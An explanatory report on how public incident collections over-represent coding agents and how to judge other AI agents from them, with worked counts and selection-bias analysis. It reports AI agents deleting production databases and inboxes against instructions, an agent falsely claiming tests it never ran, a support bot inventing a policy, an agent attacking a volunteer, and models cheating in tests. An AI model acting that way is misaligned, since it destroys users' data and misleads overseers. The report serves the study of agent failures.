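# Why coding agents dominate the public record of AI agent failures, and how to judge other agents from it

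## What is being judged: agents, failures and the public record

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands, clicking on web pages or changing records, rather than only answering in text. Companies now offer agents for work such as writing software, replying to customers, shopping on websites, sorting email and sending out repair crews. Some of their failures become known outside the organisation where they happened. The public record of agent failures is everything an outsider can read about them in incident databases, public lists of software faults, social media, the press, court files and research papers.

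People use that record to judge agents they have not yet tried. A manager might have to decide whether an agent may answer her company's customers or manage its shared inbox. Most of the vivid failures she finds may well concern coding agents, such as the one from the software company Replit that deleted a live database in 2025. She may also find failures of other agents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that deleted more than 200 emails from its user's Gmail inbox while the user was trying to stop it. But the manager cannot tell from a short list of inbox failures whether inbox agents work well, whether few people use them, or whether their failures stay private.

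### Five kinds of agent

Researchers disagree about what counts as an agent. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 widely used products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) require autonomy, the ability to pursue complex goals, direct interaction with an environment, and some generality. In practice, they look for a system that can make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and can change things on a computer. In the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors of the database, a public archive of harms involving AI, to apply the label "AI agent systems" only where the evidence shows consequential action in several steps. Having access to tools or being advertised as an agent is not enough. Wang and colleagues use a much broader definition that includes voice assistants and companion chatbots.

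The choice of definition affects any comparison between kinds of agent. A support chatbot that gives a customer false information but takes no other action counts as an agent failure under a wide definition but not a strict one, while a coding agent that deletes files counts under both. A strict definition can therefore raise coding agents' share of the counted failures even if they fail no more often than other agents.

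Staufer and colleagues sort the products they study by interface, into chat applications, browser agents and workflow tools for businesses. Sorting agents by the work they do is more useful for judging failures, because the work largely determines who can notice a mistake.

| Kind of agent | Main work, with an everyday task | Who gives the instructions | Who sees the actions | Who bears the harm |
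|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Writes, changes, runs or deploys software: fixing a bug and running the tests | A developer | Usually the same developer, in a terminal or a list of changed files | The developer and the employer; later, users of the software |
| Customer-service agent | Answers an organisation's customers or acts on their accounts: handling a refund request | The organisation sets the rules; the customer makes the request | The customer sees the replies; only the organisation can see the rest | The customer, and the organisation if it has to put things right |
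| Browsing agent | Operates websites for a user, to search, book or buy: booking a train ticket | The user | The user, if he or she is watching | The user, sometimes a seller or another customer |
| Office agent | Works on a user's email, calendar, documents or files: moving a meeting | The user | The user, often only afterwards | The user, colleagues and correspondents |
| Operations agent | Runs an organisation's processes or technical systems: sending a technician to a fault | Staff, often through standing rules | Staff who watch the dashboards and logs | The organisation and whoever depends on the service |

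With a coding agent, the same person often gives the instruction, watches the result and loses work when it fails, so that person knows an agent was responsible. With other agents, these roles tend to fall to different people. Wang and colleagues observe that the person who delegates a task, the person harmed and the person who must repair the damage are often not the same. In one of their cases, an agent that was trying out a booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore the place. That member had no connection with the agent or its user. Customers of a support agent see its replies but may not know that a machine wrote them. Most of the products that Staufer and colleagues examined do not disclose by default that they are AI.

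Some cases fit more than one kind of agent. The index lists Anthropic's Claude Code, which most people would call a coding agent, among the general chat applications because it can do other work by writing code. Wang and colleagues recount that Amazon's Kiro, a coding agent assigned to fix a bug, took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The people who lost the service had never dealt with Kiro, and the damage was the kind one would fear from an operations agent. Anyone who counts failures by kind needs a stated rule for such cases.

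### From a failure to a database record

An agent fails when it does something, or leaves something undone, contrary to its task or to reasonable expectations. Atherton and McGregor distinguish this from misuse, where a person deliberately uses a system to do harm, and from a security breach, where an attacker exploits a weakness in it. An event can fit more than one of these categories, such as when an outsider persuades a support agent to hand over someone else's account.

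An incident is one failure event, however many reports describe it. A report is a single account of the event, such as a news article, a post or a court filing. A record is a database's entry for the event. Suppose that a support agent wrongly cancels a customer's insurance. The customer complains on social media, two newspapers cover the story, an ombudsman publishes a ruling, and two databases list the case. That makes one incident, four reports and two records, and someone who confuses these terms could count one, two or four failures.

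The AI Incident Database attaches every later source to the existing record, so a lawsuit or a regulator's reply does not count as a new incident. Two years after its launch, the database held more than 300 incidents and more than 2,000 reports (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*). Counting reports instead of incidents would have given the most famous cases the most weight.

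A count of records can also understate the number of events. McGregor and colleagues introduced the "variant", a further incident with the same system, the same causes and similar harms, so that editors could group repeated events under a known one instead of researching each separately. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue devoted to agents, lets one record stand for a single event, a whole campaign or a software vulnerability. These rules are sensible for an archive, but they mean that a customer-service agent that gives 5,000 people the same wrong answer may get one record, the same as a coding agent that damaged one project.

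The collections also differ in what they count as an incident. The AI Incident Database counts alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system played a part. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, counts an event only if it led to harm, directly or indirectly, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) builds on the OECD definition. AIAAIC, another public repository, defines an incident as an event that "becomes public" (*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, 2025), which excludes failures that nobody publicised.

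Kumar and colleagues draw two distinctions that are useful for judging any agent. The first is between harm that happened and a demonstration that it could happen. In 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, leak data. The registry lists this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. For a buyer of an office agent, it is good evidence of a weakness, but it doesn't show how often the weakness causes trouble. The second distinction is between events in which the agent acted and events in which a person acted on what an AI system had written, such as a lawyer filing a brief with invented citations.

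### Ordinary faults and silent failures

Many complaints about coding agents appear on issue trackers, which are public lists, usually on the code-hosting site GitHub, where users of a project report faults. Some of these faults are ordinary software failures, which don't show how the agent behaves once it runs. Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, give the example of a user who could not run Claude Code because the installed version of Node.js, a program it needs, was unsupported. They also argue that a wrong output from the model is not a bug unless the tool goes wrong consistently. The number of bugs on a tracker is therefore a poor measure of misbehaviour, because it includes installation problems and may leave out bad judgement.

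One workable test, from *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is whether a fault depends on a particular response from the model. A dropped network connection does not, but a fault in OpenAI's coding tool Codex did. Codex started a subordinate agent to carry out a task, and the subordinate started more agents instead of doing it. The fault lay partly in the model's response and partly in the surrounding program that carried it out. Such cases are common enough that faults can't be neatly divided into the model's and the software's. Service outages fail the test however many people complain, and Atherton and McGregor keep them out of the incident database unless they cause consequential harm.

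An incident at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, shows why failures need to be sorted carefully. Customers ran into a login bug and wrote to the company's support address. An AI agent that signed itself "Sam" told them the behaviour was intended, under a policy that did not exist. The login bug was an ordinary product fault, but the invented policy was a failure of a customer-service agent. A quick reader who saw the company's name would probably classify the whole incident under coding.

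A silent failure is one that nobody affected notices, or that nobody traces to the agent. A customer who receives too small a refund may never check the sum. Another may notice but blame the company, never learning that an agent set the figure. Chen and colleagues use the narrower term "silent error" for a fluent but wrong result with no warning or error message. In one of their examples, a coding agent claimed to have tested its work in a browser, but the log, or transcript, of what the user asked and what the agent said and did showed no such test. Somebody compared the claim with the log and reported the error, so it did not remain a silent failure. The customer with the small refund has no log to check, and Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases usually lack such logs too.

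### Why a share of the record is not a failure rate

Selection bias arises when the cases that reach a collection differ systematically from those that do not. For example, a town might have 100 potholes in its business district and 100 in a residential one, and learn of them only through reports. If commuters report half of the potholes in the business district and residents report one in twenty of theirs, the town's list will show 50 potholes in the business district and 5 in the residential one. About 91 per cent of the listed potholes will be in the business district, even though both districts have the same number. Collecting reports the same way for another year would lengthen the list without correcting the distortion.

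For AI, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, identify at least three things that a raw count mixes together: how readily people observe and report incidents, how much people use the systems, and how often use leads to harm. For failures of one kind of agent, with each incident counted once, the relation is a simple product:

recorded incidents = amount of use × failures per unit of use × reporting probability

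The number of incidents in the public record is the amount of work agents do, multiplied by their failure rate and by the reporting probability, which is the chance that a failure reaches the record. Suppose a database holds ten incidents with coding agents for every one with customer-service agents. If coding agents do twice as much work and their failures are five times as likely to be recorded, the two kinds fail equally often per unit of work. If coding agents do four times as much work and their failures are ten times as likely to be recorded, they fail a quarter as often. Both cases produce the same ten-to-one ratio, so telling them apart requires information from outside the database.

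The amount of use also needs a unit, such as a tool call, a session, a user, a deployment or a person served. Which of two kinds of agent is used more may depend on the unit. The claim that the record over-represents coding agents means little until someone names the unit, because it compares their share of the record with their share of use. The claim that they dominate the record concerns only their share of the record.

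A failure rate alone is not enough to judge risk, which also depends on how bad the failures are and whom they affect, and so on what the agent has permission to do. An office agent that misfiles a document every week may be less of a worry than an operations agent that cuts off a customer's electricity once a year. Other fields have long had trouble judging risk from incident reports. NASA runs a voluntary system in which pilots and others report aviation safety problems, and Kumar and colleagues cite its warning that the reports cannot show how often such problems occur. Atherton and McGregor likewise tell researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates unless they have a defensible measure of exposure and a clear account of the bias in coverage.

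The manager with the inbox should therefore first count the failures in each collection by kind of agent, since coding agents may dominate some collections and not others. She then has to find out how failures enter the record, and adjust the counts for how much each kind of agent is used and how often its failures are reported, as far as the available figures allow. Where the record contains little about her kind of agent, she needs to look for evidence elsewhere. After that she can decide which lessons from coding agents apply to the agent she is considering.

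## Counting how much of the record concerns coding agents

Whether coding agents dominate the record depends on which collection the manager counts and how she sorts the cases. A fixed procedure lets someone else repeat her count and check it:

1. Choose one collection and note the date of the copy, since most collections keep growing.
2. Read the entry rule, meaning the conditions for including a case, and find out where the cases came from.
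3. Set aside tests and demonstrations, and count them separately from failures in ordinary use.
4. Assign each incident to one kind of agent: coding, customer-service, browsing, office or operations. Add a class for everything else, such as companion chatbots and self-driving cars, and an "unclear" class for cases that the description does not settle.
5. Work out the coding agents' share twice, first treating none of the unclear cases as coding failures and then treating all of them as coding failures.

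The unclear class is needed because many reports mention only "an AI agent", or name a model such as Claude that people use for many kinds of work. Someone classifying these reports by guesswork may well choose coding, the most familiar kind, and so find the pattern they expected. Reporting two figures shows how much the result depends on such guesses. If the collection is large, a random sample of 100 incidents gives the share that involve coding agents to within about ten percentage points.

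It also helps to define "dominate" before counting. Here it means that coding agents account for more than half of the incidents. They could be the largest single class with a much smaller share.

A second person should classify some of the same cases, because people disagree even about which cases involve an agent. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), a proposal for how companies should govern agents, used two AI models to screen 363 candidate cases. The models' classifications differed on 32, mostly over whether the system was an agent. When the first author settled those cases, the collection grew from 50 incidents to 62.

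### Sorting by product or by task

Many incidents fit one class by the product involved and another by the work it was doing. The hardest to classify are those in which a coding agent breaks a live service. Wang and colleagues describe one at a company called PocketOS. A coding agent from Cursor was doing a routine job in staging, the test copy of a service that developers use before a release. The agent used an access token that was meant for managing domain names but could also delete live data. In about nine seconds, the agent erased the company's production database and the backups.

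The product was a coding agent, and preparing software for release is coding work, but someone who sorted cases by the type of damage would file this one under operations. If a whole collection were sorted that way, the worst coding failures would be wrongly counted as operations failures, making coding agents look less dangerous than they are and operations agents more dangerous.

A workable rule is to classify each incident by the agent's task and to record the product and the damage in separate columns. PocketOS then counts as a coding failure, and so does the Kiro outage, since Amazon had assigned that agent to fix a bug. If a report doesn't describe the task, the classification has to be based on the product.

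The rule makes a difference when people use a coding product for other work. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists Anthropic's report that a group linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code for espionage. A count by product would make this a coding case, but the task had nothing to do with developing software for a customer or employer. The opposite problem occurs when people use a general-purpose product for coding. An agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, deleted a user's Gmail messages. Another OpenClaw agent offered code to a software project and, when a volunteer rejected the code, published an attack on him. A count by product would put these two failures together, while the task rule makes the first an office failure and the second a coding failure. If the two methods give very different shares for a collection, it is best to report both.

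### What the five collections include

Five recent collections are large or detailed enough to be worth counting. The first two, already mentioned, are the Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues compiled, and the set of incidents that Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University drew from two public databases. For the third, *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, searched the social network X for evidence of AI systems acting against their users' wishes. The fourth is *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models. The fifth is the CASE collection.

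| Collection | Size and period | What it includes | Tests and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 487 records, disclosed from 2022 to September 2026 | Public disclosures that involve something specific to agents, such as tool use, and that have a source the curators could quote | Included, with labels |
| Wang and colleagues | 695 incidents, 2016 to 2026 | Failures of deployed agents towards people who used or encountered them | Left out if no deployed system was involved |
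| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | 698 incidents, October 2025 to March 2026 | Posts on X with an image or a link to a chat, showing an AI system defying or deceiving someone | Removed as far as an AI classifier could recognise them |
| METR | 44 incidents, as of June 2026 | Cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions | 18 of the 44 come from METR's own tests |
| Telukunta and colleagues | 62 incidents, 2023 to July 2026 | Failures of agents that plan and use software tools, with a technical account of what happened | Benchmark studies left out, demonstrated attacks on real products included |

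The sizes add up to 1,986, but the number of separate incidents is smaller. Wang and colleagues and Telukunta and colleagues both took cases from the AI Incident Database, and the Gmail deletion appears in both the Carnegie Mellon set and the one from X. No single database is close to complete, either. Wang and colleagues found 20 incidents with "agent" in the title in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database, and only six appeared in both.

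Each collection's entry rule affects its share of coding agents. The collection from X is the clearest case. Shaffer Shane and colleagues were looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what the user or developer intended, and for behaviour that might lead to it. They searched for posts that mentioned AI together with words for deception or alarm, and kept the 3,391,950 that had an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model discarded all but 183,420 of these, and a stronger one scored the rest from 0 to 9 on the strength of the evidence. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more, and merging those about the same event left 698 incidents.

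The researchers instructed the scoring model to give low marks to ordinary errors and invented facts. The Cursor support agent that made up a company policy would probably have failed this test, because nothing suggests that it was pursuing a goal of its own. Many of the failures that worry buyers of customer-service agents, such as a wrong answer about a refund or a promise the company won't keep, are of this kind. A coding agent that deletes files after its user has told it to stop passes easily. The researchers also warn that people on X tend to be technology professionals, which may over-represent coding agents and under-represent uses in areas such as health care, education and government.

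The registry has a different limitation. Its labels can be used to count records involving coding agents, but not those involving customer-service agents. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including reports about coding agents, browsers and workplace software, and found 602 candidates, which fell to 487 after duplicates were merged. They label each record with one or more of twelve "surfaces", the parts of a system involved in the event. Coding agents, browser agents, workplace assistants, consumer chatbots and autonomous operations each have their own surface, while others cover technical components such as plug-ins and memory stores. Customer-service agents have no surface of their own, so their failures have to go under consumer chatbots, workplace assistants or "other". Because a record can have several labels, the shares of the twelve surfaces can add up to more than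 100 per cent.

Telukunta and colleagues included only incidents with enough technical detail to explain how the failure happened. Of their 62 incidents, 35 came from the AI Incident Database, 26 from companies' own accounts and researchers' disclosures, and one from an MIT repository. Requiring technical detail makes sense for studying causes, but it probably favours coding agents, because developers often have a log to draw on and customers do not.

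Some collections, such as the study of bugs in AI coding tools by Zhang and colleagues, include only coding failures by design. Adding one to a general database would raise the share of coding failures without providing any evidence about other agents.

### Separating tests and attacks from ordinary failures

Most of the registry does not consist of agents failing at their normal work. Kumar and colleagues sort the records by how each event became public:

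| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack seen in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness that a researcher or vendor disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Disclosed weaknesses and demonstrations make up 285 of the 487 records, or 59 per cent, but only five of those 285 involved actual harm. A manager who wants to know what an agent might do on a normal day should start with the 92 failures that had no attacker. Even if coding agents made up most of the full registry, they might not make up most of those 92. Security researchers choose which products to attack, and their choices affect coding agents' share of the full registry much more than their share of the 92.

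Kumar and colleagues also tested how far their results depended on a few publishers. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system had itself acted, 81 (24 per cent) involved actual harm. The largest source, an independent research site called embracethered.com, supplied 75 of the records, none of which involved actual harm. Removing them left 261 records and raised the share involving harm to 31 per cent. Removing the ten largest sources took out half of the records and raised the share to 40 per cent.

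The same test would work for the coding agents' share. The manager could remove the largest source and count again. If the share changes much, the first figure reflected one publisher's interests as much as the behaviour of agents. Kumar and colleagues did not run the test on this share. Their analysis covers harm, autonomy and the route to disclosure, but does not break the results down by surface. The data released with their paper include the full catalogue, so others can run it.

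Their employer sells products for securing agents, and they acknowledge that this conflict of interest could affect which cases they collected and how they labelled them. A second person reviewed every record but could see the first person's labels, which makes the review a weaker check than independent labelling. The conflict gives more reason to doubt the balance between attacks and accidents than the balance between kinds of agent, because a security company has an obvious reason to look for attacks but no equally obvious reason to prefer coding agents.

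METR's list is much smaller and depends even more on its sources. Of the 44 incidents, 18 come from METR's own tests of models that companies shared with it. METR had found more than 100 solutions in which a model cheated, and picked the cases that seemed most interesting in a quick review. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, which are its reports on the testing and behaviour of new models. Thirteen of these concern one model, Mythos Preview. Three incidents come from an OpenAI blog post, and companies supplied the last two anonymously. METR believes that most of the 24 incidents from published documents happened in real use, though the documents often give few details.

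Only five incidents on the list come from sources other than METR's own tests and Anthropic's system cards. Anthropic's large share is not evidence that its agents misbehave more than others, since a company that publishes nothing would have no incidents on the list. METR warns that companies may have had worse incidents that they missed or did not report.

METR collected the list of incidents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used in their own work. The full report describes each incident, so a reader could sort them by task. Even if nearly all were coding failures, this would mainly show what AI companies use agents for. The list is useful for learning how far a capable agent may go to finish a task, but it contains very little about how agents treat the public.

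### Where coding agents make up most of the cases

The Carnegie Mellon incidents are the best test of whether coding agents dominate a general database. Wang and colleagues recorded the type of agent in each case, but they report results by type of failure and by autonomy. They call autonomy low when the user takes part in each step, as in a conversation with a chatbot, and high when the agent takes the lead and the user only delegates, approves or watches. Of the 695 incidents, 453 (65.2 per cent) involved low autonomy and 242 (34.8 per cent) high.

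These figures alone make it unlikely that coding agents dominate the whole set. For a majority, they would have to account for 348 incidents. Even if every high-autonomy incident concerned a coding agent, so would another 106 in the low-autonomy group, almost a quarter of it. The published examples don't suggest that so many did. Wang and colleagues illustrate each of their twelve types of failure with one low-autonomy and one high-autonomy case, and none of the low-autonomy cases involves a coding agent. They include chatbots posing as therapists, an Alexa speaker that sent a private conversation to an acquaintance, and an Apple news alert that announced the winner of a darts final before it had taken place.

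The high-autonomy examples look very different. Sorted by task, they come out as follows:

| Kind of agent | High-autonomy examples | Products or systems involved |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 6 | GitHub Copilot, Replit, Lovable, Cursor, Google Antigravity, Amazon Kiro |
| Office | 2 | Claude Cowork, OpenClaw |
| Browsing | 1 | OpenAI's Operator |
| Operations | 1 | A Claude agent that ran a vending business |
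| Other | 2 | A bot that posted on Reddit, Tesla's Autopilot |

Coding agents account for six of the twelve cases, far more than any other class. Some of the assignments are debatable. The Copilot case concerns suggested code that a developer chooses whether to accept, which wouldn't count as agent action under a strict definition. The vending agent also dealt with customers, who talked it into giving away stock, so it could count as a customer-service agent. More importantly, the researchers chose these cases to illustrate types of failure, not to represent the collection. Even if the twelve had been chosen at random, six coding cases would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 25 to 75 per cent.

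If half of the high-autonomy incidents concerned coding agents and none of the low-autonomy ones did, coding agents would account for 121 of the 695 incidents, or 17 per cent. Their share would be half if only agents that act largely on their own were counted, and 17 per cent if agents in the broad sense were. This difference may explain why people who have read the same sources disagree about whether coding agents dominate.

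The search for incidents adds some uncertainty. Wang and colleagues found candidates using a list of 98 agent products, a database tag for agents, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. They then checked 280 of the 2,775 incidents the search had excluded and found 23 that belonged in the set. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, which may have a different mix of agent types from the ones it found.

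The collection from X can be sampled in the same rough way. Shaffer Shane and colleagues present 26 different examples of the behaviours they were looking for. By task, 11 are coding failures, such as an agent that pushed code to a live project against its instructions. One is the Gmail deletion, four involve chatbots that only replied, and one involves Claude Code transcribing a video. The one-sentence summaries of the other nine don't make clear what kind of agent was involved. The coding share is 42 per cent if none of those nine were coding failures and 77 per cent if all of them were. Coding agents are again the largest identifiable class, but they may not be a majority. These examples, too, are illustrations and not a random sample.

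A second list in the same paper shows how much the unit of counting matters. It covers eight incidents that attracted several posts each, which the researchers checked by hand to make sure that each group of posts described one event:

| Kind of system | Incidents | Posts on X |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 3 | 26 |
| Office agents | 1 | 112 |
| Chatbots | 4 | 17 |

In the coding class, Claude deleted a user's home directory, Claude Code destroyed a company's cloud infrastructure, and Google's Antigravity erased a disk drive. The list doesn't name the product in the first incident, which is classed as coding because it involved a terminal command. These are three of the eight incidents but only 17 per cent of the posts. The single office incident, the Gmail deletion, accounts for 72 per cent. Anyone who judged by the number of posts would conclude that office agents were the main problem.

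The period a collection covers also affects coding agents' share of it. Wang and colleagues include incidents from 2016 onwards, and the high-autonomy ones fall mostly in the later years. Telukunta and colleagues use a stricter definition and found a similar concentration, with 48 of their 62 incidents dating from 2025 or the first seven months of 2026. If coding agents account for about half of the high-autonomy cases, they will have a larger share of a count limited to the past two years than of one covering the whole decade. The manager should therefore compare collections over the same months. She should also choose cases that resemble the agent she is considering. An agent that can delete or send messages on its own belongs with the high-autonomy cases, where coding agents are common. One that only answers questions is more like the chatbots that make up the rest of the database.

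## How a failure becomes public, and why coding failures do so more often

Coding agents' large share of the high-autonomy cases could mean that they fail often, or only that people often hear about it when they do. A failure has to pass five stages before it enters the public record:

1. Someone notices that something has gone wrong.
2. Someone traces it to the agent.
3. Someone has evidence that would convince an outsider.
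4. A person with that evidence has a place to publish it and a reason to do so.
5. A collector, such as a journalist, a database editor or a researcher, picks up the published account.

A failure becomes public only if it passes every stage, so its chances of passing each one multiply. Suppose one kind of agent's failures have an 80 per cent chance of passing each of five stages, and another kind's have a 50 per cent chance. About 33 per cent of the first kind and 3 per cent of the second would reach the record. These figures are invented, but they show that coding failures could be ten times as likely to become public without a huge advantage at any one stage.

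### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community for people who start software companies. In July 2025 he tried Replit's agent, which builds software from plain-language descriptions, and posted about it as he went. The AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reproduces an article from The Register, a technology news site, that followed the case through his posts. On 12 July he was pleased with a prototype he had built in a few hours. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. The next day he found that his live database was gone, although he had told the agent not to change any code without permission.

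Lemkin could hardly have missed the loss, because the agent had deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). Tracing the loss was also easy, because he could question the agent he had been instructing. The agent replied that it had acted without authorisation. An agent's account of its own actions is weak evidence, though, and one of these replies was wrong. The agent wrote that the database could not be restored, but Lemkin reported on 19 July that the restoration had worked.

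Lemkin posted screenshots of the replies on X. He had been writing about Replit in public for almost a week, so he already had readers following the story. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes his post of 18 July, which accused Replit of deleting the database during a code freeze, when nobody may change the software. On 20 July Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted production data. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reported that Masad also promised a refund and an investigation, and wrote that he had contacted Lemkin as soon as he saw the complaint. Masad's confirmation is much better evidence than the screenshots, and he might never have given it without the public complaint.

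Collectors picked up the case quickly. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, is dated 19 July. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists the case as Incident 1152, with five reports, and Wang and colleagues later included it in their collection. The OECD's description, which an AI system wrote, refers to permanent data loss, while the AI Incident Database's entry mentions that the agent delayed the recovery by wrongly ruling out a rollback. Someone who read only the OECD's entry would think the loss was worse than it was.

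Few users have an audience like Lemkin's. An employee who lost a database in the same way could have noticed the loss, traced it and saved the chat, but might have told only a manager and Replit's support staff.

### Noticing a failure and tracing it to the agent

Developers have many ways to notice that an agent has gone wrong. They run tests, small programs that check whether the software still behaves as it should. Broken code often produces an error message. Tools for managing code also display a "diff", a list of the lines that changed, so a developer can see that the agent edited a file nobody had mentioned. A customer has no comparable way to notice that a support agent has misread the company's refund policy.

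The faults that Chen and colleagues studied give an idea of how often users can see that an agent has failed. All 255 depended on a particular response from the model. In 71 cases the session crashed, in 34 the user saw an error message in place of a normal reply, in 33 the agent repeated the same action in a loop, and in 9 it hung. These make up 58 per cent of the total. The other 108 were silent errors, which gave the user no sign that anything was wrong.

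In one of the silent errors, OpenAI's Codex had edited several files in a Java project when the program around the model shortened the long conversation to a summary that left out those edits. Codex then drew up a new plan as if the work had not begun. The user got no warning but could still find the fault by comparing the chat history with the files. All 255 faults come from users' reports, and users can't report errors they don't notice, so the share of silent errors among all faults, reported or not, is probably higher than 42 per cent.

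Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (reposted by The Greek Courier, 2026) provides indirect evidence about users noticing failures. New users, with around 10 sessions behind them, interrupt Claude Code while it is working in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users do so in about 9 per cent. Perhaps people learn with practice to recognise when the agent is going wrong.

The difference between 5 and 9 per cent has other possible explanations. Users interrupt to give feedback of any kind, so an interruption doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has failed. The difference may also come from a change in how people supervise the agent. Claude Code asks by default for approval of each action, so a new user can stop a bad action by refusing it. Experienced users more often let the agent run without approval, and then they have to interrupt to stop it. They are also the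 users who chose to keep using the product, and they may have been more attentive from the start. The figures cover only one coding tool, so they can't show that developers notice more than the users of other agents do.

Developers may be watching coding agents less closely than they used to. The longest stretches that Claude Code worked on its own grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, according to Anthropic data reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. A developer who leaves an agent alone for 45 minutes has to judge it largely by the result.

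Once a developer has noticed a failure, the command log usually shows whether the agent caused it. Determining which part of the agent was at fault is much harder. In 168 of the 255 cases that Chen and colleagues studied, users proposed or demanded a change to the harness, the program that surrounds the model and carries out its responses. The projects' developers accepted a change to the harness in 62 cases and blamed the model in 39. In 116 they joined the discussion without settling where the repair belonged, and in 38 they did not respond.

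In one of these disputes, a user complained that Codex had overwritten the user's changes to a file without asking, and suggested that the harness check a file's version before changing it. An OpenAI developer replied that the company had tried this and that the model itself had to improve. Such disputes still put the failure on record, because they happen in public and both sides agree that the agent was responsible. By contrast, a customer who gets the wrong refund may not learn that an agent was involved.

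### Saving the evidence and publishing it

Many coding tools save a transcript of each session, and some developers put these transcripts on GitHub along with their code. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used such transcripts to study 20,574 real coding sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. A tool called SpecStory saves chat histories in a folder inside the project, and the researchers found 14,789 sessions by searching GitHub for folders with that name. The other 5,785 came from developers who had agreed to publish their session logs from another tool, Entire.io.

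Developers have a practical reason to report failures on public issue trackers. A report may get the fault repaired, and other users can add details or a temporary solution. One report about LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, drew 81 comments and 124 thumbs-up reactions. In 114 of the 255 cases that Chen and colleagues examined, users submitted code for a repair, which the developers accepted in 43. A company can usually fix a support agent's mistake, such as an incorrect refund, without making it public. Companies also have reasons to keep failures private, such as protecting their reputation and their customers' personal data.

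Researchers can collect developers' reports with little effort. GitHub lets programs download a project's whole list of issues, and Chen and colleagues collected 32,373 issues from four projects this way. Sorting the reports takes longer, and two of the researchers each spent about 150 hours on it. Language models may reduce this work. Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, built a program that uses them to label agent bugs, and tested it on material from GitHub and the programmers' question site Stack Overflow. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's collection from X also relied on posts that anyone could search.

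Each of these studies adds to the public record, and other researchers can reuse its data. A researcher studying wrong refunds in the same way would need a company's permission to read any of the conversations.

### What bug reports and rejected code leave out

Issue trackers supply a lot of evidence, but most of it concerns ordinary product faults. Zhang and colleagues looked at the trackers of three coding tools, which together held 26,675 issues. They downloaded the 6,051 closed issues with a bug label and removed duplicates, obsolete reports and cases of user error. That left 3,864 bugs: 2,343 in Claude Code, 1,192 in Codex and 329 in Google's Gemini CLI.

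The largest group of bugs, 826, came from connections to other services, such as a server rejecting a request or a login key expiring. Configuration and installation caused another 613. Only 385 bugs, or 10 per cent, came from what Zhang and colleagues call AI logic and behaviour. In 80 of these, the tool misidentified the models or subscription available to the user, which has little to do with judgement. The model did not follow explicit instructions in 145 cases and gave incorrect output in 122.

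The other 3,479 bugs are mostly faults that any complicated program might have. The distinction is inexact, because a tool that loses the conversation history falls under "state and context management", although its user would see an agent that had forgotten its instructions. But Chen and colleagues found a similar proportion using a different method. Of the 3,037 bug reports they examined by hand, 255, or 8.4 per cent, depended on a particular response from the model. Counting every bug report as an example of agent misbehaviour would therefore overstate the number of such examples in the reports about tenfold.

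Trackers also miss a lot of misbehaviour. Zhang and colleagues note that users rarely report a model's ordinary mistakes, such as a misunderstood request. Rephrasing the request is often easier than writing a bug report, and developers have little to work with when a mistake doesn't recur. The researchers also included only closed issues, which left out faults still awaiting a decision.

Chen and colleagues found 11,288 bug reports that involved a call to a model and kept only the 3,037 that had attracted enough attention. For the two coding tools in their study, this meant a proposed code change or comments from at least three people other than the author. The rule gave them enough discussion to understand each fault, but it excluded any failure that only one user had described. The other two projects, LangChain and CrewAI, are toolkits for building many kinds of agents. They supplied 83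 of the 255 faults, so not all the failures in the study are coding failures. But they are all failures that developers encountered, and a developer building a support agent may report a crash that no customer ever sees.

Other researchers study pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project that its maintainers can accept or reject. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Ehsani and colleagues and by Alam and colleagues, of agents' pull requests that maintainers did not accept. GitHub records these decisions, so researchers can find rejected pull requests even if nobody complained about them.

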